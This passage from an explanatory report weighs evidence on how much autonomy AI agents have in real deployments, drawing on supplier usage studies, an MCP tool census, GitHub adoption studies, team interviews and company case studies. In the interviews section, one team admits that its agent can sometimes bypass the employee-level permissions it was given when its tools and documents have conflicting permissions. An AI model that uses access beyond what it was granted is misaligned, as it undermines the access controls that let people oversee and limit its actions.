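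Claude Code was 0.26 points ahead even among sessions that used Sonnet, a mid-range model, so its more frequent use of Anthropic's more capable models does not fully explain the gap. This comparison is better evidence that capability alone does not determine autonomy than the smooth trend is. It also fits Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a design decision.

The comparison doesn't show that chat users are holding back from delegating more. Someone who cares about every sentence of a blog post may choose chat because it makes revision easy, while someone who just needs a page of text may choose Claude Code. The post written from a single prompt may also be worse. Anthropic compared how people worked but didn't measure which results readers preferred.

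People also use AI for fewer tasks than it could help with. In its research on labour-market impacts, Anthropic cites a published estimate that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, and finds that the share in actual use is smaller. Use could spread to more tasks, but a worker could use Claude for all of them and still approve each step.

### What the user brings

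For its study of expertise, Anthropic used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people and assign each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. This division is closest to the consultant or approver roles on the five-level scale, which the study did not use.

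A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions. The number of actions per prompt rose to about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions and was about eight when the user kept control of execution.

The model also rated each user's expertise in the task, regardless of their job. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they specify exactly which rules a Python script must follow and notice when it breaks one. Each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in novice sessions, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions.

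Much of that difference seems to come from the kinds of work experts do. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up the five-point scale. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that would compound to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

Expert sessions also succeeded more often. Anthropic's strictest measure, verified success, required a model to judge that the user had achieved their aim and find hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or saved code. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most sessions at least partly succeeded, including 77% of novice sessions and 91–92% of the rest. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time,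 while everyone else did so 5–7% of the time.

These figures suggest that how much an agent can usefully do on its own depends partly on the person directing it. An organisation that gives novices and experts the same permissions may get very different results from them. But the model rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that goes smoothly may make its user look more expert than they are.

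In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success only slightly more often than people in other occupations (34% versus 29%). This small gap helps explain how coding agents could spread beyond software teams. But Anthropic can't see whether users later kept or discarded the code, so the figures don't establish that it went into use.

### OpenAI's records

OpenAI has published a comparable study of Codex, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). It compares people with personal accounts, people at organisations that pay for OpenAI's products, and OpenAI's own staff. The figures below are for periods ending around 11 June 2026. A "skill" is a reusable set of instructions for a task.

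| Measure | Personal accounts | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of text produced by Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Codex's share of text is much higher than its share of users because the few people who adopt it use it heavily. Among engineers at outside organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of all text but 26.8% of the average engineer's text. A supplier could truthfully report either number, but only the lower one describes a typical engineer.

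Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption depends on access to files, management expectations, skills and review processes as well as model capability, because use differs among places where the same model is available. OpenAI's history supports this argument. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of text rose from about 20% in early April to 75% within a month, while the company was running training sessions and encouraging wider use. Better tools may have contributed, but the internal campaign probably explains much of such a fast change.

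OpenAI is an unusual workplace because its staff know the models well, can use them as much as they like and work close to the people who build them. The Next Web questions how representative they are, given that their employer sells the product. The gap between OpenAI and its customers therefore shows that more use is possible under favourable conditions, but not that a hospital or a bank would be better off copying OpenAI.

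Customers are giving Codex larger jobs. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of personal-account users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A model estimated those hours for a small sample of users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The share also rises if people send more requests, because each one is another chance to reach eight hours. It counts requests whether or not Codex completed them.

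The amount of text is also a poor measure of results. Virtualization Review (2026) points out that output tokens, the units in which OpenAI counts text, are not the same as completed work or economic value. An agent that writes a long program, fails and starts again produces more tokens than one that gets it right the first time.

Codex is also moving beyond programming. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than five million weekly users in June. About 20% of them were knowledge workers outside software development, and that group was growing more than three times as fast as developers. Developers still lead by a wide margin, and software development also leads in Anthropic's figures. The boundary between agents and chatbots is unclear in these records, since Codex used a tool in 60.3% of its turns and ChatGPT did so in 21.9%.

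### When people become the bottleneck

If organisations remove most of the obstacles to using agents, the time staff have to read the agents' output becomes a limit. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's own workforce, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week.

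*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions that employees used to manage agents, for example by building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%.

This is a more practical explanation for the overhang than distrust. Giving an agent more work creates more output to check. Checking takes time or money, and the people responsible for it have no more hours than before. Agents could run for longer if staff checked less, but more mistakes might then get through. Idle agents may not be a problem anyway. Hochstein (2026) observes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

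### What suppliers can and cannot see

Usage records are good evidence that agents do regular work in software. Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week per user, which is hard to explain as experimentation. The records are much weaker evidence that users rely on agents. Neither company's records show what would happen if the agents stopped, and an API call looks the same whether it supports a payroll system or a demonstration. The records also leave out any later review by customers' staff, so some deployments may have more oversight than the records suggest.

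Both companies also profit from the belief that agents are capable and underused. Axios notes that Anthropic gains users and investors if its technology seems revolutionary. The claim of an overhang especially helps a company that sells agents, because it implies that customers should delegate more. Anthropic did publish details that weaken its case, including the January decline and the overcounting of human involvement. But outsiders can't rerun the analysis without the transcripts, and the agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would be more reassuring if one of them had nothing to sell. Neither company's records cover agents that run on Google's models.

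In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish figures on how well it oversees its internal agents, and plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access to its systems and data. These evaluators could check what Anthropic reports about its own agents. Customers would also have to open their records before anyone could say how many of the million sampled calls led to work that people used.

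## Public traces in agent tools and open-source code

Developers publish many of their agent tools on open websites, and coding agents often sign the changes they make to open-source programs. Outside researchers can count these traces without asking a supplier for its records, and others can repeat the count.

### A census of 177,436 tools

The largest count of agent tools comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined MCP servers published from the protocol's release in November 2024 to February 2026. Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Adding servers from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, brought the total to 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates and used a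 Claude model to discard documentation and unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

The model also sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read or fetch data, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, help the agent analyse or plan. Action tools edit files or send cryptocurrency, for example. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

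The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and monthly downloads of MCP servers rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Over the full 16 months, action tools went from 27% of downloads to 65%, mostly because of tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Among servers from registered companies such as PayPal and Stripe, the share rose even more, from 21% to 71%, so hobbyists alone can't explain the increase.

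Stein also sorted the tools by the kind of work they support:

| Kind of work | Share of published tools | Share of server downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | 67% | 90% |
| Business management, finance and customer service | 18% | 5% |
| Scientific research and technical analysis | 5% | 3% |
| Art and culture | 3% | Under 1% |
| Education and human resources | 1% | Under 1% |
| Everything else, including healthcare, industry and logistics | 5% | 1% |

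Software's lead is even larger here than in Anthropic's API records. Healthcare is grouped with several other fields in the last row, so it accounts for at most 1% of downloads. But a hospital would probably keep its tools private, so the census would miss them.

Payments are the clearest example of agents gaining access to riskier actions. The UK AI Security Institute's research summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, counts 46 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and over 1,200 a year later. The paper includes one more month of data and counts 1,578. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. These counts cover published servers, though, and don't record whether any money moved. In other high-stakes occupations, the tools mostly handle less risky tasks. For example, medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

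Agents also help build the tools that other agents use. In January 2025, 6% of new servers showed signs of AI help within their first month. By January 2026 the share was 55%, and a month later Stein put it at 62%. A server counted if it showed a single sign, such as one commit that named Claude Code as co-author, so the figures include servers that people wrote mostly by themselves. They also leave out servers whose developers removed the signs.

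### What a download counts

Stein could match only 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total, to download records from npm and PyPI, where programmers get JavaScript and Python software. A download means that a person or an automated process installed the server, but not that an agent ever called its tools.

The download count can be too high or too low. A team that creates a fresh virtual computer for each coding job may install the same server hundreds of times. Remote servers and the ready-made connectors in Claude's chat product need no download. Coding agents also have built-in tools for reading files and running commands, so an agent could repair auth.ts without using an MCP server.

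Stein warns that the downloads may mostly show which tools developers are piloting, not which ones they use in routine production. The census is therefore much better evidence of what people are building for agents than of what work now depends on them. Smithery's records, which count uses, offer a partial check. IT tools made up 80% of uses there between January and August 2025, compared with 90% of downloads in the census. Software leads on both measures, though downloads seem to exaggerate its lead.

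The 65% figure for action tools has another weakness, because the study counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a browser server with 20 action tools and a weather server with two perception tools were each installed 100 times, the study would count 2,000 action downloads and 200 perception downloads, giving action tools a 91% share. Part of the rise could therefore come from the popularity of servers that split their work into many small tools. When Stein classified whole servers by whether they reach open environments such as the web, the change was smaller, from 41% of downloads to 50%.

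### A protocol that rivals share

MCP's spread among competitors is stronger evidence of infrastructure, at least on the second of the four tests, shared standards and suppliers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted MCP by 9 December 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's launch announcement that day. Anthropic set up this Linux Foundation body with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new foundation took over MCP, Block's agent goose, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a standard file of instructions for coding agents on how to build and test a software project. More than 60,000 open-source projects and agent products already used AGENTS.md.

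Anthropic promised in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) that MCP's governance would stay the same after the transfer, with its existing maintainers making the decisions. But the transfer gave rivals some assurance that Anthropic could not simply take the standard back.

Anthropic also reported more than 97 million downloads a month of the kits that programmers use to build MCP software, compared with the 78 million server downloads that Stein found over 16 months. Installing software that uses MCP can automatically download a kit, so the larger number is a poor measure of how many people use the protocol.

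In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had grown from three projects to ten, including the Agent2Agent protocol and a system from Alibaba for running agents in a sandbox. It had 305 member organisations, among them the Royal Bank of Canada and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its executive director, Mazin Gilbert, said that agents were "becoming institutional infrastructure" (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Membership is weak evidence for that, because a top-level founding membership costs $350,000 (Willison, 2025), a small sum for Google or Microsoft, and a bank may join to influence the rules long before any of its own work depends on agents.

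A technical change to MCP in July 2026 is more informative. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that MCP's designers originally had in mind one application talking to a program on the same computer, so the two sides kept a connection open and remembered its state. The new version drops these sessions, which lets an operator spread requests across many machines without worrying about which one handled the last. Few people would need that for a trial on a laptop, so the change suggests that some organisations run MCP on a large scale or expect to soon.

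The new version is also incompatible with earlier ones, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. Developers who want to adopt it must adapt what they have already built, so a decision by one group of maintainers creates work at many companies. MCP therefore does well on the test of shared standards. But a common protocol also makes individual agents easier to replace, because a company can connect the same server to Claude or ChatGPT. Companies could come to depend more on MCP and less on any one agent.

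### How researchers find agents on GitHub

Studies of GitHub examine the work more directly. Programmers save their changes to a project in units called commits. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to the project's main version, and other people can review it first.

Coding agents often leave marks in both, and *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) catalogues them. In October 2025, a search for the email address that Claude Code uses to sign its work returned about 2.7 million commits. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, used the catalogue to look for 63 agents in 128,018 projects. They searched for four kinds of mark:

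- files that give agents instructions, such as CLAUDE.md
- commits that name an agent as author or co-author
- branches, or separate lines of work, with names such as "copilot/fix"
- pull requests with an agent's name as a label

Each project had at least ten stars, 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some recent activity, so the sample leaves out most student exercises and abandoned experiments. The team excluded ambiguous marks such as CONVENTIONS.md files, which many projects write for human readers. They also checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand and found that at most 2% of each group were clear mistakes.

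On 21 February 2026, 15,467 projects had agent files or version-control settings that kept such files private. Another 12,951 had neither but contained at least one marked commit. Together, these 28,418 projects give the lower estimate of adoption, 22.20%.

The higher estimate allows for agents that leave no marks. Only 61.03% of the projects with agent files also had marked commits. If marked commits reveal the same proportion of users among projects without agent files, then the number of users there is

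12,951 ÷ 0.6103 ≈ 21,220.

Adding the 15,467 projects with agent files gives 36,687, or 28.66% of the sample. This assumes that every project with an agent file uses agents, but some developers surely added a file, tried an agent once and gave up. Robbes and colleagues call the estimate very rough.

Both estimates also count a project as an adopter if it has just one file or one commit. Among projects that had agent files and at least ten later commits, about 18% had agent marks on more than a fifth of those commits, and 27% had no marked commits.

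### Why adoption looks both common and rare

A follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), applied the same method to 12,794 projects created after late August 2025. In early April 2026, between 71.83% and 76.15% of them showed signs of agent use. The older projects had reached 26.46–32.89% by then, up about four points in six weeks.

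The three-quarters figure can't be generalised to all new software. The new projects had at most about seven months to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines, which is easier with an agent. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may favour projects that use agents. Many of the new projects are also tools for AI agents, whose developers are unusually likely to use agents themselves. One developer created more projects with agent marks than Microsoft did.

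*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Across 2,361 popular projects with 25,264 agent pull requests in total, the median project had only one or two in the three months from May to July 2025. The average was about 11, because a few projects had very many. The data cover only Copilot, Codex and Claude Code. Every project in the sample had at least one agent pull request, so the study can show how heavily these projects use agents but not what share of all projects use them.

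*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that agents' share of commits in the projects it followed, excluding ordinary bots, grew from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported that AI accounted for 17.2% of the pull requests submitted to 1,152 projects in the second quarter of 2026.

| Source | Period | Measure | Result |
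|---|---|---|---|
| Raida and Hou | May–July 2025 | Agent pull requests in the median popular project that had any | 1–2 in three months |
| Robbes and colleagues, first study | February 2026 | Established projects with any sign of agents | 22–29% |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | March 2026 | Commits marked as AI work | 6.7% |
| Robbes and colleagues, follow-up | April 2026 | New projects with any sign of agents | 72–76% |
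| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | April–June 2026 | Submitted pull requests from AI | 17.2% |

Timing explains part of the difference. Raida and Hou's data end before the first of the new projects began, and Robbes and colleagues found that adoption accelerated sharply in early 2026.

The rest of the difference between studies' results comes mostly from what each study counts. Suppose 100 projects receive 100 pull requests each, and agents submit none in 75 of the projects, two per project in 20, and 60 per project in the other five. A study of adoption would correctly report that 25% of projects use agents. A study of only those projects would correctly report a median of two agent pull requests, and a study of total activity would correctly report that agents submitted 340 of the 10,000 pull requests, or 3.4%. Open-source software probably looks like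 this, with many projects that have tried agents and a much smaller group that uses them constantly.

### Hidden agents and private code

These counts miss any agent that leaves no trace. Codex does not sign its commits, and Claude Code users can turn signing off. Some developers let an agent write the code and then commit it themselves. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) points out that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code also submit pull requests through the developer's own account. *AgenTag* (2026) warns that researchers who identify agents by account name will label some AI work as human.

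Robbes and colleagues found indirect evidence of how common this is. In the older projects, the median commit that appeared to be human added 10 lines, and the median AI-assisted commit added 30. In the new projects, the figures were 29 and 42. Commits may be larger when a project is young, but that should affect both kinds. The apparently human commits were nearly three times as large in the new projects, while the AI-assisted ones were 40% larger, so agents probably wrote a good many of the apparently human ones.

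In the first study, Robbes and colleagues selected the 500 projects with the largest drops to zero in their share of marked commits. Half of them had since added or changed a file of instructions for agents, which few people would do after they stopped using agents.

The published counts are therefore best read as a minimum for the number of projects that agents have worked on, but not for the number that use them regularly, since a project counts even if it tried an agent only once. The counts could also rise without any change in use if a supplier started signing every commit by default. Researchers are trying to detect unsigned work from the code and its history, as in *Agent or Human?* (2026), but in August *AgenTag* still described the ability to tell AI pull requests from human ones as unproven.

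None of this evidence covers private code, where most commercial programming takes place. Robbes and colleagues expect companies to use agents more than open-source volunteers do, partly because employers pay for the tools, but their evidence is thin. In the first study, the public projects of 20 large organisations were about 42% more likely than average to have agent files, but the follow-up found no such gap among new projects. A company's public code may also be a poor guide to how much it uses agents in private systems, such as those that handle payments or customer records.

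### Whether the work was any good

Robbes and colleagues counted only commits that reached a project's main version, so somebody had accepted them. The median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines, compared with 11 for human commits. In a sample of 790 commits by Claude Code, 36% added features and 30% fixed bugs. In an earlier study of human commits, only 17% added features, and routine upkeep was the most common kind.

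Acceptance is a weak test of quality, though, because the person who accepts the work is often the one who asked for it. In 78.9% of the pull requests that Raida and Hou classified, one person both reviewed the agent's work and added commits. "Reviewed" must be meant loosely, because only 24.2% of agent pull requests in the wider dataset they sampled received a formal review, and 39.7% drew a review or comment from any account other than the author's, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*. Many small projects have only one active developer, so human work in them may get no more scrutiny.

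Larger commits are not necessarily better. AI-assisted commits also delete more lines than human ones, which could reflect useful cleanup or repeated rewrites of code that didn't work. Robbes and colleagues did not measure how long the new code lasted or how often it was reverted. They cite a study of projects that adopted Cursor. In that study, development sped up for the first two months, but the code grew more complex and automated checks raised more warnings over time.

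The adoption rate also doesn't measure how much other software depends on a project. Robbes and colleagues give a small open-source library the same weight as a game with ten stars, even if thousands of programs rely on the library. A faulty change to such a library could affect people who have never used an agent.

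## Interviews with deploying teams and companies' own accounts

Usage records and public traces show how much freedom people give agents, but not why. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked the people who build the agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and six running pilots. They also collected 306 survey responses from practitioners, 86 of them about systems in production or pilots. The study calls all 86 systems "deployed", so its survey figures don't distinguish regular use from trials.

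### What the teams build

The deployed agents work in 26 fields. Technology accounts for 48% of the agents, finance and banking for 44%, and corporate services for 42%. The shares total more than 100% because one agent can count in several fields. Only 69 people answered this question, so the gap between technology and corporate services is about four systems, and the order means little.

Software engineering has a much larger lead in Anthropic's usage records, partly because Anthropic counts tool calls, while Pan and colleagues count each system once. Finance may also be overrepresented in their study. Four of its authors work at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the survey respondents probably skew towards the researchers' professional networks.

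Most teams keep their agents simple and under close control:

| Finding | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
| The team uses off-the-shelf models without further training | 70% | 20 interviewed teams |
| People check whether the agent's output is right | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
| The team has no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

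These samples are small. Even if the 31 people had been chosen at random, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Pan and colleagues also looked for agents that had reached real users, so their study provides little evidence about agents that never did.

Most of the interviewed teams evaluate their agents by comparing versions on live users, collecting feedback and monitoring the agent in service, rather than by using a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers). Some have little choice, because regulated fields lack public data to build a benchmark from, and a team that adapts its agent to each client would need a new benchmark for each one. About half of the survey respondents use a language model to judge the agent's output, but every interviewed team that does so also has people review some of it.

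Seventeen of the 20 teams use closed models, which only the supplier can run or change, so the supplier has some power over how the agent behaves. Teams adjust their instructions and tests to one model's habits, and a newer model can break a working agent even if it is better overall. One team keeps old models running alongside new ones for this reason. This is better evidence of dependence on shared suppliers than a customer list would be, because it shows what happens when a supplier changes something.

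The interviews offer less support for the idea that failures spread. Among surveyed systems, 92.5% mainly serve people, and just over half serve the organisation's own employees. A mistake therefore usually reaches a colleague who can catch it before it reaches anyone outside. Several teams chose to start with employees for that reason.

Respondents seem satisfied with their agents. Of those who had evaluated an alternative, such as ordinary software or human labour, 83% preferred the agent. But this group had already put agents into pilots or production, so most people who preferred the alternative would have dropped out of the sample. Only 39% of the deployed systems had been explicitly compared with an alternative.

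### Preparing insurance approvals

One interviewed team built an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. The agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks. The team set these steps and their order in advance, but the agent works out how to complete each one by itself. Sixteen of the 20 teams use structured workflows like this one, often because they adapted a process that staff already followed.

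A language model then scores its confidence in each result. Experts review the cases with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The random sample helps them find errors that received high scores, which they would miss if they reviewed only the low-scoring cases.

An agent that handles insurance paperwork doesn't need to be fast, because nurses and doctors do this work on top of their main jobs and a case may wait a long time before someone starts it. Interviewed teams reported that agents taking several minutes were still about ten times faster than people at background jobs of this kind. Fifteen of the 20 agents can work without giving anyone an immediate answer, which also leaves time for review.

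Insurance requests have no equivalent of a programmer's test suite. An error may be noticed only when a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money. The team therefore had to build its own test data with help from experts. Pan and colleagues studied how teams build agents rather than how well each one performs, so we can't tell from this case whether patients got treatment sooner.

### Why teams keep agents short

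Interviewed teams gave three reasons for limiting the number of steps: the problems are complex, the agent's plans vary from run to run, and long runs are slow. Unreliability also matters more as a job gets longer, because each step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose every step has to be right, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time:

- 10 steps: 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, so the job succeeds about 90% of the time.
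- 100 steps: 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366, so the job succeeds about 37% of the time.

For the 100-step job to succeed 90% of the time, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time, which means making only a tenth as many errors.

The calculation assumes that an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Real errors probably cluster. An agent that misreads the request may get dozens of steps wrong in one job and none in the next. If 100 jobs of 100 steps each contain 100 wrong steps in total, the error rate is 1%. When those errors are spread at random, about 63 jobs contain at least one and fail, but if they all fall in five jobs, the other 95 succeed.

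Clustering therefore makes 37% too pessimistic. But the figure could also be too optimistic, because an agent measured at 99% reliability on short jobs may do worse later in long ones, for example by losing track of earlier instructions.

#### Checking and retrying

The calculation also leaves out repairs. Suppose software checks every step, catches half of the errors and lets the agent try again once. A step now succeeds if the agent gets it right the first time, or if the check catches the error and the second attempt works:

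0.99 + (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.99495.

The improvement looks tiny for a single step, but it makes a large difference over 100 steps.

| Set-up | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% per step, no checks | 90% | 37% |
| 99% per step, check catches half of errors, one retry | 95% | 60% |
| 99% per step, check catches nine in ten errors, one retry | 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% per step, no checks | 99% | 90% |

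A good check can therefore help as much as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many errors. These figures assume that the check never rejects correct work and that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the agent failed because it misunderstood the task, it may well repeat the mistake, and retrying will help much less.

More frequent human review also reduces the number of steps an agent needs. Suppose a reviewer checks the work every ten steps, spots any error and sends the agent back to the last checkpoint. The agent needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.904 = 1.11 attempts at each block, so a 100-step job takes about 111 steps. With a single review at the end, it needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.366 = 2.73 attempts at the whole job, or about 273 steps. Shorter runs also make each mistake easier to find.

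Frequent checkpoints require about 11 reviews instead of three, and real reviewers miss things. If reviewers approve almost everything, as Claude Code users do with permission prompts, the extra checkpoints could add clicks without catching many errors.

Coding agents probably get more freedom than others because their work is easy to check automatically. Only one of the 20 teams lets its agent explore without a fixed workflow. That agent maintains computer infrastructure and works in a sandbox, and its changes must pass automated tests before they reach live systems.

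### How far the 2025 limits still apply

The strongest models the interviewed teams named were Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Models can now do much longer jobs, so the ten-step figure describes how teams worked in 2025, not a limit on what agents can do today. New interviews would probably find longer runs, at least where automatic checks are good.

Some reasons to control agents will remain even as models improve. An insurer takes time to respond, however good the agent is. In a smaller group of survey answers, 69% of systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data, which teams have to protect even from an agent that makes few mistakes.

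Teams also limit harm by restricting what their agents can access or change. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read information but not change anything. Three run agents in sandboxed or simulated environments. Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but admits that the agent can sometimes bypass them when its tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

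More recent accounts suggest a move towards limiting agents' authority. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the ride-hailing company Lyft sends customer issues involving fraud or safety to people, but doesn't script every step its agents take. Nick Ung of Lyft argues that a tightly scripted agent can't handle situations its developers didn't expect. This is a reasonable objection to the fixed workflows of 2025, although Lyft is only one company, and customer support is easier to hand back to a person than many other jobs.

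### What companies choose to publish

Companies' own accounts are newer than the interviews and name real deployments, but the companies decide what to include. Lorica looked at deployments in banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers, and warns that most of the published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment, connected an agent to live data from its machines. In an internal benchmark, the agent cut the time for a diagnosis from 20 minutes to about 20 seconds. This speedup applies only to diagnosis, and a technician's day also includes driving to the building and repairing the machine.

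Companies rarely publicize their failed AI projects. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research company, is an exception, reporting that 88% of its AI proofs of concept never reached widespread deployment. It gave the figure while describing the shared platform it built to fix the problem, so it had some reason to stress how bad things had been. Still, if other companies have similar records, their success stories will make agents seem much more likely to reach production than they are.

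### DBS Bank's credit memos

DBS, a Singapore bank, uses agents to help prepare credit memos, the documents in which bankers request approval for a loan to a company. The agents collect information from annual reports, industry research and the bank's own records, and write a first draft. According to The Asian Banker, DBS announced the full rollout on 19 August 2026. About 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers were to get the system, after a pilot with 150 people.

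This is fairly good evidence of a pilot turning into production use, because the bank named the job, the staff and the size of the trial. However, 1,500 is the number of people who get the system, and some of them may rarely open it.

The accounts also disagree about what the system consists of. finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* describes agents that perform more than 70 tasks. The Business Times, in a May 2026 interview with DBS's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, reported as many as 70 agents, and Lorica gives 70 to 80, citing a Google Cloud blog post. The number of agents is a poor measure of autonomy, because a bank could split the work on the same memo among seven agents or 70, and at DBS a person would still make the final decision.

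DBS says credit memos and related work can take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, and it aims to cut that by at least 30%. For a manager at the top of that range, a 30% cut would free

0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12,

or 12% of working time, which is nearly five hours in a 40-hour week. That would be a worthwhile saving, but it is a target. DBS has yet to publish a measured saving, and the accounts also leave out how often bankers find errors in the drafts and how long they spend correcting them. Loan quality would be the most important measure, and it could take years to show up, because a company that gets a bad loan may not default for some time.

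Euromoney's *Asia's best digital bank 2026* (2026) credits DBS with about S$1 billion (US$770 million) in economic value from AI in 2025, before the credit-memo rollout. That total covers more than 2,000 AI models in over 430 uses, so it does not show how much value came from agents.

Tan also told The Business Times that staff had created 10,000 personal agents within a few months. Creating an agent takes little commitment. Each of the 200 to 300 participants at a leadership meeting learned to make one, and some of those agents were probably never used again.

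DBS could still come to rely on its agents. Tan said that relationship managers now have more time to meet clients. If DBS fills that time by giving each manager more clients, it will struggle to return to writing every memo by hand. Tan also expects AI to leave the bank with far fewer than the roughly 3,000 production engineers it used to have. Cuts on that scale would make agents expensive to remove, but her comment is only a prediction about staffing.

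### Duke Energy's grid studies

Before a new power plant or data centre can connect to the electricity grid, engineers have to study whether the lines and equipment can handle it. They collect the applicant's data, build a computer model of the grid with the new connection, simulate different conditions, look for overloads, propose fixes and write a report. Long queues for these studies delay new connections.

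*Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), a presentation published by FERC, the US energy regulator, explains why this work suits agents. Each step is well defined, and most of the delay comes from putting the steps together. Existing engineering software does the calculations, while the agent sets up cases, runs the software, compares results and tries again if something goes wrong.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells such a system. *From Generative to Agentic*, a set of AWS slides (Wang, 2026), describes how the work is divided among five agents, which extract and check the application data, build scenarios, run simulations, propose fixes for violations and write the report. Reviewers, engineers and lawyers remain involved along the way.

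Lorica reports that Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses agents to coordinate grid-planning simulations, and that its engineers review the results and make the decisions. This puts the engineers in roughly the approver's role (L4), although an engineer who also directs parts of the study would have more control. The account comes from an AWS press release from September 2026.

Duke and AWS had been working together publicly for some time. AWS (2026) listed a Duke IT manager and its own staff as speakers at a February workshop on connecting data centres and power plants with agents. AWS has a stake in this because it sells the agents and needs grid connections for its own data centres. Santamaria (2026), who runs AWS's energy and utilities business, writes in *Utilities can use AI to solve grid backlogs* that the utilities moving first are getting faster approvals, fewer outages and lower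 costs.

Some support comes from a source with less to gain. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that Duke and PJM, the largest US grid operator, are finding AI useful for parts of the connection process. The limit to parts of the process is important. If an agent halves simulation time but most of the wait is for legal negotiation, the applicant will barely notice.

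To judge Duke's system, an outsider would need to know how many studies it has completed, how long studies took before and after it was introduced, and how often engineers changed its results. Knowing how many wrong results engineers missed would be even more useful, but that number is harder to get.

The simulations give engineers a better check than most office work allows, because they can show that a proposed fix still leaves a line overloaded. But a simulation tests only the case it is given. If the agent enters the wrong size for a power plant, the software will still produce a result, and an engineer has to notice the mistake.

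### A partial reversal in customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats. The assistant could manage refunds and returns. Klarna said it did the equivalent work of 700 full-time staff and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents.

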